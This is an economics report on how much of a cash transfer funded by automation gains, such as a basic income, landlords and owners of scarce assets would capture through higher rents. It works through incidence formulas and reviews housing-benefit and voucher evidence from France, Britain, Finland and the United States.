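# Who captures cash transfers funded by automation gains: recipients, landlords or owners of other scarce assets

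## How economists work out who ends up with a payment

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person or household, with no conditions. Governments or the companies that build artificial intelligence could use one to share the wealth that automation creates. A common objection is that recipients would not keep the money, because landlords would raise rents and owners of other things whose supply cannot grow quickly would raise their prices. Some supporters of UBI accept part of this objection. Widerquist, in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?*, expects landlords to capture some of a basic income but not all of it. How much they would capture is a question about prices, of a kind economists have long studied, mostly in work on taxes.

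### One tenant and $1,000 a month

Suppose a tenant takes home $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it in rent. She begins to receive another $1,000 a month. Her landlord knows about the extra money and can raise the rent when the lease ends.

If only one tenant gets an extra $1,000, her landlord can't raise her rent much, because she could move to a similar flat nearby that is priced for tenants without the extra money. Only the cost and trouble of moving would discourage her. If every tenant in the city gets the money, more people bid for the nearby flat too, and its rent also rises. Who ends up with the money therefore depends more on how the whole market adjusts than on what one landlord knows or wants.

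Economists use "incidence" to mean who is better or worse off because of a payment or tax once prices have adjusted, regardless of who receives or pays it on paper. Stantcheva's lecture notes, *Tax Incidence and Efficiency Costs of Taxation* (2022), give an example in which gasoline costs $1.50 a gallon and the government puts a 50-cent tax on sellers. The pump price rises to $1.80, and sellers keep $1.30 after paying the tax, so they bear 20 cents of it and drivers bear 30. The split would be the same if the government collected the tax from drivers. Cowen and Tabarrok explain in their textbook that who benefits from a subsidy also does not depend on who receives the government's check. Either the tenant or the landlord can therefore gain from a housing benefit paid to the other.

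The capture share is the part of each extra dollar of transfer that goes to sellers or owners through higher prices for the same goods. If a $1,000 transfer raises a tenant's rent by $200 for the same flat, the capture share is 20%.

Three elasticities determine how large it is. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls for the same price rise, written here as a positive number. The income elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. For housing, "quantity" can mean the number of homes, but floor space is often the better measure, since people with more money may want a larger flat rather than a second one.

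A scarce asset is one whose supply cannot grow quickly or at all, such as well-located land or, for a time, computing capacity. Its owner can earn a scarcity rent, which is the income that scarcity adds beyond what is needed to keep the asset in use. In this report, "rent" alone means what a tenant pays.

### A subsidy that grows with the rent

Suppose first that the government pays a fixed percentage of the tenant's rent instead of giving her cash. Stantcheva derives the incidence of a small tax by finding the price change that brings supply and demand back into balance. The same calculation works for a subsidy, with the sign reversed.

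Write S for the supply elasticity and D for the demand elasticity. Let the subsidy cover s percent of the rent, and let the landlord's price go up by p percent as a result. Landlords then offer S × p percent more housing. The tenant's own cost has fallen by roughly s − p percent, so tenants want D × (s − p) percent more. The market balances when the two are equal:

S × p = D × (s − p)

Rearranging gives the landlord's share of the subsidy:

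p / s = D / (S + D)

If the elasticity of demand is 0.7, the elasticity of supply is 0.5 and the government subsidizes 10% of a $1,000 rent, the rent rises by 5.8%, or $58. The tenant saves the remaining $42 of the $100 subsidy, and the amount of housing rented rises by 2.9%. If the supply of housing is fixed, the landlord gets the whole subsidy, because tenants will want more housing than there is until the rent has risen by the full $100.

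Brewer, Browne and colleagues point out in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* that theory implies landlords get more of a rent subsidy when tenants' demand is *more* elastic. This feature of the formula surprises people who have learned that flexible buyers come off best. Tenants who respond strongly to a lower price try to rent much more housing when the subsidy arrives, and they bid against one another for it. Tenants who need a basic flat, and would want no more housing at a lower price, don't start bidding against one another in this way.

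### Plain cash

Cash works differently because it does not change the relative price of housing. The tenant who gets $1,000 a month may spend it on food, travel, debts or a better flat. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) says that cash raises demand by raising income, and that this demand is spread over many goods, so demand for each rises only a little.

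Borg, Gentile Passaro and Hermo (2022), in *From Workplace to Residence*, a study of minimum wages and rents, work out what such a shift does to a local rental market. Let income rise by m percent and write Y for the income elasticity. At the old rent, tenants would want Y × m percent more housing. A rent increase of p percent takes D × p percent off that wish and brings S × p percent more housing onto the market. Balance requires

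S × p = Y × m − D × p

and so p = Y × m / (S + D).

To turn this into cents per dollar, write h for the share of income that the tenant spends on rent. A rent increase of p percent costs her h × p percent of her income, and the payment was worth m percent of her income. The capture share is therefore

h × Y / (S + D)

The numerator is the part of the payment that initially goes toward housing. With a rent share of 0.3 and income and demand elasticities of 0.7, the two formulas give these results. The last column applies the second formula to the tenant on $4,000 a month.

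| Supply elasticity of housing | Landlord's share of a rent-proportional subsidy | Landlord's share of plain cash | Rise in a $1,200 rent after $1,000 in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 100% | 30% | $300 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 17.5% | $175 |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | $78 |

In every row, landlords capture exactly three tenths as large a share of the cash as of the subsidy, because the income and demand elasticities are set equal and the formulas then differ only by the rent share. Changing the demand elasticity alone moves the two results in opposite directions. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.3, with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the landlord's share of the subsidy drops from 58% to 37.5%, while the landlord's share of the cash rises from 17.5% to 26%. Tenants keep more of a cash transfer when they are more willing to give up space as rents rise.

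The value of 0.7 for the income and price elasticities is a round number, chosen because most evidence puts both below 1. *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis* (Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu, 2016) finds that American housing demand responds less than proportionally to income and to price. *Housing Demand, Inequality, and Spatial Sorting* (Finlay and Williams, 2023) concludes from household spending data that housing is a necessity, meaning that its share of the budget falls as people get richer. An older report, *Income Elasticity of Housing Demand*, used data from a housing allowance experiment in two counties, one in Wisconsin and one in Indiana, to estimate a long-run income elasticity of 0.19 for renters and 0.45 for owners. If 0.19 were right and the other inputs stayed the same, landlords would take about 8% of a cash payment with fixed supply and 5% with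 a supply elasticity of 0.5. So if 0.7 is wrong, it probably overstates the landlords' share.

*The Microgeography of Housing Supply* (Baum-Snow and Han, 2024) estimates supply elasticities for all urban neighborhoods in the United States. The average is 0.5 for floor space and 0.3 for the number of homes, so the middle row of the table is close to the American average. Using 0.3 instead raises the landlord's share of cash to 21% and of the subsidy to 70%. The paper finds that elasticities vary more within metropolitan regions than between them. Supply is more responsive away from the center, where more land is undeveloped, the land is flatter and there is less regulation.

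Economists also disagree about how to measure supply elasticity over the long run. In *Why We Still Don't Know Much About Housing Supply Elasticity*, Broxterman, Liu and Yezer (2019) use models of city growth to show that elasticity should be lower in larger cities, and that building rules which apply uniformly need not change it. The second result is hard to reconcile with the usual view that regulation makes supply inelastic. A supply elasticity of 2 now looks optimistic for American cities. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) report that homebuilding has slowed so much in places such as Miami and Phoenix that they no longer look very different from Los Angeles, where supply has long been tight.

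### Why the landlord cannot take it all

The landlord gets only $300 of the $1,000 even in the top row of the table, where nobody can build anything, so something other than new construction must be limiting the rent.

At the old rent, every tenant in the city would want about 17.5% more space. No more is available, so rents rise until tenants no longer want more than they have, which takes a 25% increase, from $1,200 to $1,500. If landlords tried to take the whole $1,000 by asking $2,200, tenants would be no richer than before after paying the rent, and housing would cost far more relative to everything else. Some would take a lodger, move in with a partner or go back to their parents. If the demand elasticity held at 0.7 over so large a change, tenants would want nearly a quarter less space than there is. Owners of the empty flats would earn nothing from them, so they would cut rents to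 fill them.

The landlord's real limit, then, is the tenant's willingness to put up with less housing. A rent increase reduces demand for two reasons: housing has become dearer compared with other goods, and the tenant has become poorer. Standard demand theory splits the demand elasticity accordingly, into a pure substitution part, C, and an income part equal to h × Y. In the worked example the income part is 0.21, which leaves 0.49 for substitution. Put this into the cash formula and it becomes

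h × Y / (S + C + h × Y)

The result reaches 100% only if S and C are both zero, meaning that supply is completely fixed and tenants won't give up any space at any price. In that case, rents would rise until tenants had exactly the same housing and other goods as before. People who fear total capture often argue from fixed supply alone.

Bruenig (2017), in *Weird UBI Argument About Rents*, argues that if rent increases consumed every gain in disposable income, then a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and a more generous welfare state would be pointless too, because each works by raising disposable income. Yet people do end up better off when their incomes rise, even in expensive cities. This is a good argument against the claim that landlords capture the whole gain, but it has little force against the claim that they capture 20 or 30% of it. That would still be a serious loss for a program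 meant to help poor tenants, and landlords may well capture a similar share of wage increases.

Recipients could also lose the whole payment in two other ways, neither of which depends on housing alone. The first is that many goods are scarce at once. The cash formula holds for any good, with h as that good's share of spending. If a good takes 2% of income, its supply is completely fixed, and its income and demand elasticities are equal, higher prices for it can absorb only about 2% of a payment. But these shares add up across goods. If housing takes 30% of income, childcare places and medical appointments take 10% each, and nobody can expand the supply of any of them, about half the payment goes into higher prices. If everything people buy were in fixed supply, the whole payment would go into higher prices.

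The second route is new money without extra output. If a government created the $1,000 for everyone in an economy already producing all it could, prices would rise generally, and recipients as a group could buy no more than before. Poorer households would still gain, at the expense of richer ones and people holding cash, because $1,000 is a larger percentage of a small income. Automation could weaken this effect if it raised output along with the payments, but only for goods that machines can make more of.

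### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas assume small changes in a single competitive market where everyone is a tenant and nobody pays extra tax, though some of these assumptions matter more than others.

A payment worth 25% of income is not small, but the approximation causes only a small error if the elasticities stay constant. Solving exactly with constant elasticities gives a rent increase of $167 instead of the table's $175, and $71 instead of $78. The fixed-supply figure does not change.

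Treating housing as one market is a stronger assumption. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on housing, a pattern that Grossmann, Larin and colleagues (2021) call Schwabe's law. Suppose a second tenant has $2,000 a month and pays $800 in rent, and the supply elasticity is 0.5. If she competes for the same flats as people whose incomes have risen by 25% on average, her rent rises by 14.6%, or $117, and she loses 12% of her $1,000 payment. If poor tenants instead compete mainly with one another, in cheap neighborhoods where the payment has raised a typical income by half, her rent rises by 29%, or $233, and she loses 23% of the payment. The same payment and housing stock can therefore produce quite different losses, depending on how separate the cheap end of the market is.

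The assumption of competition is also doubtful. When many sellers compete, extra demand raises prices only if supplying more costs more per unit. Cunha and colleagues note that where a few sellers dominate, cash can raise prices even when unit costs are constant, under certain assumptions about demand. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, by Weyl and Fabinger, extends the principles of tax incidence to such markets. Elasticities still matter there, but the simple ratio is no longer enough to work out who benefits.

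Prices may also respond differently to gains and losses. According to Stantcheva's notes, Finland cut value-added tax on hairdressing by 14 percentage points in 2007 and reversed the cut in 2012. Hairdressers passed on only about half of the cut to customers, but nearly all of the increase. The basic model does not account for this difference. Evidence from the withdrawal of an old payment may therefore be an unreliable guide to the effects of a new one.

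Local taxpayers have to fund the transfer unless the money comes from outside the local economy. Widerquist separates net beneficiaries, whose transfer exceeds the extra tax they pay to fund it, from net contributors. He expects upward pressure on housing costs where net beneficiaries live and downward pressure where net contributors live. Tracing these effects properly requires a general equilibrium analysis, in which all prices, wages and taxes adjust together.

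### A dearer home or a better one

Rents in a city can go up after a cash payment without any landlord capturing anything, because tenants may have moved to better homes. In the middle row of the table, the rent on the original flat rises by $175. Tenants also rent about 7% more space, which adds roughly $87 for the tenant on $4,000, so her housing bill goes up by about $262. Only the $175 counts as capture, because she got more space for the $87 and the landlord or builder had to spend money to provide it.

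A study that looks only at what people pay will therefore overstate capture. Brewer and colleagues studied cuts to British housing benefit, including their effect on large families who lost their entitlement to a rate meant for five-bedroom homes. These families' rents fell by £19 a week, but by only £12 with the area and number of bedrooms held constant. The remaining £7 or so reflects families living in cheaper kinds of homes, though the estimates for this small group are imprecise. The data do not record features such as damp or a new kitchen, so if tenants gave up quality of this kind, even the adjusted figure would attribute too much to landlords.

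### Time, land and ownership

Housing supply in a given city is more elastic over longer periods. In the month after a payment starts, the housing stock has not changed, so the top row of the table is the natural guide. Over several years, owners can convert attics, replace small buildings with larger ones and build on empty sites. Baum-Snow and Han attribute about half of the response in the number of homes to new construction, with teardowns and renovations also important. This added supply reduces the effect on rents over time, whereas leases delay the effect. Borg and colleagues expect advertised rents to move soon after incomes change, but sitting tenants' rents to move only when the lease is renewed. A study of all tenants over six months may therefore find a small effect just when the pressure on vacant flats is greatest.

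Land is the asset that remains scarce in the long run. Stantcheva illustrates this with a tax on soft drinks in Berkeley, California, in a deliberately extreme version where customers can easily shop elsewhere. Shop workers do not bear the tax for long because they can take jobs in the next town. Shop owners are stuck with their premises at first, but later they can close and invest their money elsewhere. Land cannot be moved, so its owners eventually bear the tax through lower rents on their sites. A housing payment has the opposite effect. It raises rents, which attracts builders, who compete for sites until building earns them only an ordinary return and the gain passes to landowners. Lasting scarcity rent accumulates in the land part of a rent, since the building part mostly pays for something that people can produce more of. This is why Widerquist, among others, would tax the value of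 land but not of buildings.

Finally, many recipients own the homes they live in. They don't pay the higher rent, so they keep their whole payment, and their homes also rise in value. Borg and colleagues find that around 60% of American households in the lowest fifth of incomes rent, against 12% in the highest fifth. If tenants lose 17.5 cents of each dollar to higher rent, and tenants and owners receive equal amounts, landlords get about 10 cents of each dollar paid to the lowest fifth and 2 cents of each dollar paid to the highest. Averages over all recipients therefore understate the loss to poor tenants, who bear nearly all of the loss within their income group.

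### When the gain turns into a sale price

Landlords can also collect years of higher rents in one go, by selling. Capitalization is the rise in an asset's sale price when buyers expect it to earn more in future. For an increase that buyers expect to last forever,

rise in sale price = extra yearly income / interest rate

Suppose the landlord's flat brings in $175 a month more than before, or $2,100 a year, with no extra costs. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer would pay $2,100 / 0.05 = $42,000 more for it. Buyers wouldn't pay more than that extra $42,000, because the same money in a bank at 5% would also earn $2,100 a year, and if the increase were smaller, competing buyers would bid the price up.

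If buyers expected the payments and the higher rents to end after ten years rather than last forever, they would add only about $16,000 to the price. They would also add less if they expected new construction to bring rents back down. A jump in property prices therefore reflects buyers' beliefs about politics and construction as well as today's rents. Adding that jump to the higher rents would count the same gain twice, because the price is the present value of future rents.

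The $42,000 goes to whoever owns the flat when buyers come to expect the payments. Someone who buys it a year later collects the higher rent but has already paid for it in the purchase price, and so earns an ordinary 5% return. If the government then ended the payments, the later owner would lose the $42,000 and the earlier owner would keep the gain.

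## Housing benefit in France, Britain and Finland

Governments have changed housing benefit rules many times, often for only some tenants, which lets economists estimate how much of the money landlords capture. Their estimates range from 78% of each extra euro in France to about 1% in Finland. Differences in how the benefits are designed may explain part of this gap, since some work like a percentage subsidy on rent and others more like cash. The same benefit can work either way, depending on how much rent the tenant pays.

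### Who pays when the rent goes up

If a landlord adds a pound to the rent and the state adds a pound to the benefit, the tenant has no reason to object or look for somewhere cheaper. If the benefit stays the same, she pays the extra pound herself, as she would with a cash transfer.

In 2010 the British benefit for private tenants followed both rules. Tenants with low enough incomes and savings could claim up to a cap, the Local Housing Allowance rate, which depended on their area and family type. According to Brewer and colleagues, the full benefit was the rent plus £15 a week, or the cap if that was lower. With a cap of £120, a tenant whose rent was £100 received £115. If her rent rose to £105, her benefit rose to £120, so the state paid the whole increase. She paid any further increase herself.

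From April 2011 the government phased out the £15, and the benefit became the rent or the cap, whichever was lower. In the example, the state would then cover rent increases until the rent reached £120, and none beyond that. The original plan had been closer to a cash transfer, because entitlement under the pilot scheme did not depend on the tenant's own rent, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Paying Housing Benefit to claimants*.

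The Finnish allowance pays 80% of accepted housing costs for a household with little or no income, and less as income rises. It does not cover rent above a ceiling. *The Incidence of Housing Allowances* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2022) found that rent exceeded this ceiling in 83% of the monthly payments it studied. In those cases, a higher rent for the same flat would not have raised the allowance. Until 2015, the ceiling applied to rent per square metre, so a single person could get a larger allowance by renting a larger flat, up to 37 square metres. Since then, the ceiling has applied to total rent, regardless of the flat's size.

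Ferey (2018) explains that housing benefit in France rises with rent and falls with household earnings. Rent above a ceiling does not increase the benefit.

Even for tenants above the ceiling, these benefits differ from cash because they depend on renting. A young adult who lives with her parents gets no housing benefit until she rents a place of her own, whereas a basic income would pay her either way. Housing benefit can therefore bring new tenants into the market even where it doesn't encourage existing tenants to pay more.

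### France extends its benefit

In the early 1990s, France extended housing benefit to low-income households that had not qualified before, including students. In *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, Fack (2006) used this reform to estimate the effect on rents. Each additional euro of benefit raised new claimants' rent by 78 cents, leaving them 22 cents for other spending.

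Fack's French-language article on the reform, *Pourquoi les ménages pauvres paient-ils des loyers de plus en plus élevés ?*, uses national housing surveys to compare rent growth among the low-income households that gained eligibility with rent growth among households that the reform did not affect. Its estimates run from 50% to 80%, so 78% is near the top of Fack's own range.

The comparison works only if the two groups' rents would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If demand for student rooms was rising for other reasons, such as growing university enrolment, part of the 78 cents would be due to that demand rather than the benefit. Better housing is a less likely explanation, since Fack found at most a small improvement in quality. Fack attributes the high figure to a housing supply that hardly responded in the short and medium term.

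Supply did respond later, at least for the smallest homes. Grislain-Letremy and Trevien (2023) found that the long-term effects of French housing subsidies included higher rents overall, even for tenants who received no subsidy, and more housing. A few years after the extension, the rents of small dwellings stopped increasing significantly, and the number of one-room homes grew, partly through new building. Fack's estimate may therefore describe the years before builders and owners had caught up with demand.

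### Britain cuts its benefit twice

In 1996 and 1997 the British government reduced the maximum benefit for new claimants only. Gibbons and Manning (2006), in *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, compared these tenants with existing claimants. The new claimants' benefit fell by 10 to 15% relative to that of existing claimants, and rents fell by 6 to 11%. Landlords bore between 60% and two thirds of the cut. Gibbons and Manning found no evidence that tenants had moved to worse housing.

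New claimants differ from existing ones in ways that affect rent, most obviously in that many have just signed a lease. Gibbons and Manning adjusted for the length of the tenancy, but in an earlier version of the paper they reported that their two data sets gave different results, though both indicated that landlords bore some of the burden. The figure of 60% or more is therefore less certain than it looks when quoted alone.

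The second round of cuts began in 2011 and affected about a million households. The government removed the £15 and lowered the cap from the median local rent for the relevant type of home to the 30th percentile, the level below which 30% of rents fall. Existing claimants lost the £15 on the anniversary of their claim and usually faced the lower cap nine months later. Two similar tenants in the same town could therefore receive different benefits for some months because one had first claimed in August and the other in November.

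Brewer and colleagues used this accident of timing to study 239,723 claimants in monthly government records. In the working-paper version, the average claimant had lost £8.31 a week in benefit when the lower caps arrived, while rents for the same size of home in the same area were 73 pence lower than they would have been otherwise. Eleven months later, the loss was £6.84 and the fall in rents 79 pence. Tenants therefore bore about 90% of the cut, though given the margin of error, landlords could have borne as much as about a quarter when the caps arrived, and possibly more later.

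This design can miss an effect on rents, because if all tenants compete for the same flats, a benefit cut for one group lowers everyone's rent. Brewer and colleagues therefore also compared people who made new claims between June and November 2011 with people who had done so a year earlier. The later claimants received £8.21 a week less in benefit and paid 46 pence a week less in rent, so tenants bore about 95% of the cut.

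That is only partly reassuring. About two thirds of new claims come from people who stay in the same home after their circumstances change, so many of these claimants were not negotiating a new lease. Most existing claimants would also not face the lower caps until 2012, so demand had not yet fallen by the full amount.

Landlords bore a much larger share of the cut for some groups of tenants. Single people aged 25 to 34 had been able to claim for a one-bedroom flat but could now claim only for a room in a shared home. They lost about £13 a week, and their rents for the same kind of accommodation fell by £4.80, so landlords bore 37% of the cut. For the large families who lost the five-bedroom rate, landlords bore 40%.

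Brewer and colleagues argue that the old rules had paid for more housing than these tenants needed, so when the benefit shrank they were more willing than others to give up the extra space, and landlords had to accept lower rents. This fits the subsidy formula, in which landlords gain more when tenants' demand is more elastic. Another possible explanation is that people react faster when they lose a lot of money. Brewer and colleagues doubt this because claimants in the most expensive parts of London lost £42 a week, yet their rents fell by only about £6. But that estimate is so imprecise that landlords could have borne more than half of the London cut, so it is weak evidence against this explanation.

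The records show the contract rent, which may differ from what the landlord received. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that rent arrears increased after the cuts. If tenants never paid those debts, landlords lost more than the figures show.

### Finland's conflicting results

When a housing allowance depends on rent, a tenant whose rent is below the ceiling receives a larger allowance if the rent rises for any reason. Allowances and rents therefore rise together even if landlords capture nothing. To measure capture, researchers need changes in the allowance that rent changes did not cause.

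Kangasharju (2010), in *Housing Allowance and the Rent of Low-income Households*, used a 2002 Finnish reform that changed allowances by different amounts depending on the home's location, size and age. In a sample of about 12,000 tenant households, an extra euro of allowance raised private rents by 60 to 70 cents. Kangasharju found no effect in municipal housing, where landlords do not set rents according to the market. The private-sector result holds only if, without the reform, rents for the homes whose allowances rose most would have grown at the same rate as other rents.

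Other economists then tried to reproduce Kangasharju's study. Eerola and colleagues mention a failed attempt, and VATT's *Impacts of housing subsidies and taxes* acknowledges that the failure has cast doubt on the study's reliability. VATT, the Finnish state's institute for economic research, had published an earlier version of the paper.

Essi Eerola and Teemu Lyytikäinen, whose study appeared in a journal in 2021, tested whether Finnish landlords captured the housing allowance. They used the old rules, under which the ceiling on rent per square metre fell in steps as flats got larger, so that a flat of 30 square metres had a higher ceiling than one of 31. VATT's *Housing allowance has less impact on rents than previously believed* (2017) explains that if landlords captured the difference, rents would show the same steps. Records of all allowance recipients from 2008 to 2013 showed no such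 steps in rents for small, privately rented flats in large towns.

VATT called the margin of error low. Eerola and Lyytikäinen were more cautious in later work with colleagues, which put the standard error at 15 cents per euro. With a standard error that large, their method could reliably detect only effects of about 42 cents or more. The steps in the ceiling were also small, and tenants and landlords may not have noticed them.

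The 2015 reform allowed a much sharper test because it replaced the ceiling per square metre with a ceiling on total rent, which made the allowance far more generous for small flats. Eerola and colleagues compared private-market flats of 15 to 25 square metres with those of 35 to 45 square metres. The allowance rose by €68 a month more for the smaller flats, but their rents rose by only about €2 more, or 3 cents per extra euro of allowance. Among flats observed both before and after the reform, rents rose by 9 cents per extra euro. The researchers' preferred estimate, which used the whole range of changes in the allowance, was 1 cent, with an upper limit of about 6 cents.

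These results come from new leases, so old contracts were not holding rents down. Tenants hardly reacted to the reform either. Recipients in small flats stayed no longer than before, and those who moved in the first years after it were no more likely to choose small flats. With no extra demand for small flats, their landlords had no reason to charge more.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table gives the landlords' share in each study, whether the benefit went up or down.

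| Study | Change in the benefit | Comparison group | Landlords' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fack | French extension, early 1990s | Households the reform did not affect | 78% |
| Gibbons and Manning | British cuts, 1996–97 | Tenants already claiming | 60–67% |
| Brewer and colleagues | British cuts, 2011–12 | Claimants whose cut came later | About 10%; up to 40% in some groups |
| Kangasharju | Finnish reform, 2002 | Claimants whose allowance changed by a different amount | 60–70% |
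| VATT | Steps in Finnish ceilings, 2008–13 | Flats on the other side of a step | Near zero |
| Eerola and colleagues | Finnish reform, 2015 | Flats whose allowance rose less | About 1% |

Leases that delay rent changes explain little of this. Brewer and colleagues found much the same split between tenants and landlords eleven months after the caps fell as at the start. The Finnish data on new leases run to the end of 2019, almost five years after the reform, and rents in small flats had still not risen relative to rents in other flats. The large effect that Gibbons and Manning found appeared quickly.

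Unmeasured differences in housing quality do not explain much either. In Britain, they could make the estimate of the landlords' share too high, but correcting for this would lower the 2011 study's estimate too. In Finland, following the same flats over time raised the estimate slightly. In France, Grislain-Letremy and Trevien detected no effect of the subsidies on quality.

There is more support for the explanation based on who pays the next pound of rent. The caps of the 1990s were based on average local rents, so they hit tenants with above-average rents, for whom the state had been paying the excess. These tenants suddenly had a strong reason to bargain or find somewhere cheaper. In 2011, only about 40% of claimants had rents below the cap and so had a surplus to lose. Most already paid at least as much as the cap, so if they stayed put, a lower cap took away a fixed sum, much like a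 cut in cash. Landlords bore a larger share of the loss for claimants whose rents had been at least £15 below the cap, reaching 25% after eleven months. Brewer and colleagues suggest that these tenants may also have been better negotiators, which could explain part of the difference.

The UK Housing Review (2024) describes a series of changes to British housing benefit since 2010 intended to contain spending. Governments froze the caps for several years, returned them to the 30th percentile in 2020, froze them again and restored them in 2024. As rents rise during a freeze, more tenants have rents above the cap and receive a fixed sum, which makes the benefit more like cash. When the cap rises again, tenants whose rents are still above it receive a larger fixed sum. For tenants whose rents are now below it, the state again pays each extra pound of rent, up to the cap.

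The share of tenants who receive the benefit also affects what a study can detect. Suppose that three in ten tenants receive a percentage subsidy and that all tenants compete for the same flats. With the elasticities of the earlier worked example, landlords would take 58% of the money through higher rents for all tenants. A recipient's own rent would rise by only 17.5 cents per euro of subsidy, and tenants without the subsidy would together pay the other 41 cents. A comparison of recipients with other tenants would show no effect, because rents would rise equally for both groups.

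Eerola and colleagues make a similar calculation for Finland, where about 30% of private tenants receive the allowance. If the market is fully competitive and every tenant's rent rises by 1 cent for each extra euro of allowance per recipient, landlords get 3% of the extra spending. At the upper limit of 6 cents, they get 20%, mostly from tenants who receive no allowance.

Landlords in such a market could capture Fack's 78 cents only if recipients made up most of the tenants and new claimants competed mainly with one another, as students might for rooms near a university. A study of rent grants for students in central Jerusalem, which Brewer and colleagues cite, found that landlords captured four fifths of the money and that rents rose for students with and without grants. Young single people also passed on more of the British cut to their landlords than the average claimant did. These results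 suggest that the French figure reflects an unusual group of tenants in a narrow part of the market, at a time when few new small homes were available.

Scarce housing alone does not let landlords capture a large share of a rent subsidy. Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies* that subsidies can work even where supply is tight, if tenants do not change their housing choices in response. The supply of rental housing in their data changed modestly at most, so new building cannot be the main reason rents stayed flat.

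Weak comparison groups best explain why the Finnish estimates conflict. The gap between Kangasharju's 60 to 70 cents and the later estimates is very large for two versions of one country's allowance, and an attempt to reproduce the earlier result failed. In Britain, differences between tenants explain part of the gap, since the later study finds shares of up to 40% among people who more closely resemble the claimants of the 1990s. The remaining gap of 20 points or more could come from the disagreement between Gibbons and Manning's data sets or from chance.

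### What carries over to cash

The high estimates are a poor guide to how much of a basic income landlords would capture, because they measure housing benefit, which people receive only if they rent and which often rises with their rent. In the earlier worked example, landlords' share of a cash payment was three tenths of their share of a percentage subsidy. Applying that ratio to Fack's 78% gives landlords about 23% of a cash payment, and Gibbons and Manning's range gives 18 to 20%.

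This conversion is rough because it assumes that the benefits acted entirely like percentage subsidies, which the ceilings prevented. For tenants whose rent was above a ceiling, the benefit was already close to cash, so multiplying by three tenths lowers the estimate too much. But some of the French effect may have come from young people who left their parents' homes because the benefit made it affordable. Cash would encourage this less, because they would get it without moving out.

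The low estimates come from benefits that worked more like cash for most recipients. They are evidence against the claim that landlords raise rents whenever they know tenants have more money. Finnish landlords could look up the new rules, and tenants in small flats had about €70 a month more to spend, but rents barely changed. However, a basic income would differ from the Finnish allowance in ways that could raise rents more.

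A cash transfer funded by automation gains would go to all tenants at once, whatever the size of their flats. The Finnish studies compare the rents of different flats, so an increase common to all of them would not appear in the results. VATT acknowledged in 2017 that the study of the stepped ceilings could not show whether the housing allowance raised the general level of rents.

A permanent payment would also give people more reason to change their housing. Only 56% of Finnish allowance spells in the sample lasted more than a year, compared with 67% of tenancies. Few people would move because of a benefit they expect to lose soon, but someone with a secure income for life might well rent a larger flat or stop sharing one.

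If everyone received the money in a fully competitive market, the Finnish rent effect of 1 to 6 cents would rise to between 3 and 20 cents per euro. That range includes the 17.5 cents in the worked example for cash, so the Finnish result does not rule it out.

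## Housing vouchers in the United States

The Housing Choice Voucher, often known as Section 8, helps low-income households rent from private landlords. It serves more than 2.8 million households, according to *Housing Vouchers and Neighborhood Effects* (Park, 2025). A household with a voucher typically pays 30% of its income toward rent. The government pays the landlord the rest, up to a ceiling that depends on the size of home the household needs. Local housing authorities set the ceiling within 10% of a federal figure, the Fair Market Rent, which is usually the 40th percentile of rents across a whole metropolitan area.

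Most poor tenants get no voucher, because the government funds a limited number and housing authorities ration them by waiting list. *Are Landlords Overcharging Housing Voucher Holders?* (Desmond and Perkins, 2016) reports that 67% of poor renting households received no housing assistance of any kind in 2013. If vouchers push up rents across a market, these households pay more without receiving any assistance.

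### Why a tenant below the ceiling does not bargain

When a voucher holder's rent is below the ceiling, the government pays for any increase up to the ceiling, as the British government does for a tenant whose rent is below the cap. A voucher holder with an income of $1,000 a month and a ceiling of $1,100 pays $300 whether her rent is $800 or $1,100.

Housing authorities try to make up for voucher tenants' indifference to rent differences below the voucher's ceiling. They must check that the rent is reasonable compared with similar unsubsidized units before a tenant signs a lease and before any increase. Many tenants also rent above the ceiling and pay the excess themselves. *Does HUD Overpay for Voucher Units, and Will SAFMRs Reduce the Overpayment?* (Olsen, 2019) reports that about 52% of voucher rents were below the ceiling, 12% were at it and 36% were above it. If landlords could always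 charge the maximum, far more than 12% of rents would be at the ceiling.

### What vouchers do to other tenants' rents

*Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing* (Susin 2002) compared rent growth in metropolitan areas with many vouchers and with few, from 1974, when the program began, to 1993. In the 90 largest areas, vouchers had raised rents at the cheap end of the market by 16% on average. As a result, low-income tenants without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more in rent, while recipients gained $5.8 billion in subsidy, so poor tenants as a group lost $2.4 billion.

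On these figures, landlords gained $1.41 from unsubsidized tenants for every dollar of subsidy. Under the formula for a percentage subsidy, this gain never exceeds a dollar. A result this large needs strong evidence, although the gain from a voucher could exceed a dollar in principle. A recipient who pays the same for any flat below the ceiling may want far more housing than she would rent with a percentage subsidy. If other tenants are very reluctant to give up space, rents then have to rise a lot before the market balances.

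Eriksen and Ross (2015), in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, used a more convincing comparison. Between 2000 and 2002, the government increased the number of vouchers by an average of 18% in the 134 metropolitan areas they studied, though the increase varied widely from place to place. They followed 8,388 rental homes from 1997 to 2003 to test whether rents for the same homes rose more where the number of vouchers grew more. Overall, a 10% increase in vouchers raised rents by 0.07%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

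That average combines rent increases for some flats with decreases for others. A 10% increase in vouchers raised rents by about 0.4% for flats within 20% of the Fair Market Rent and lowered them by about 1% for flats below 80% of it. Eriksen and Ross think that new recipients left the cheapest flats for better ones near the voucher ceiling. In areas with a housing supply elasticity below 1, rents near the ceiling rose by 2.3%, or about $18 a month.

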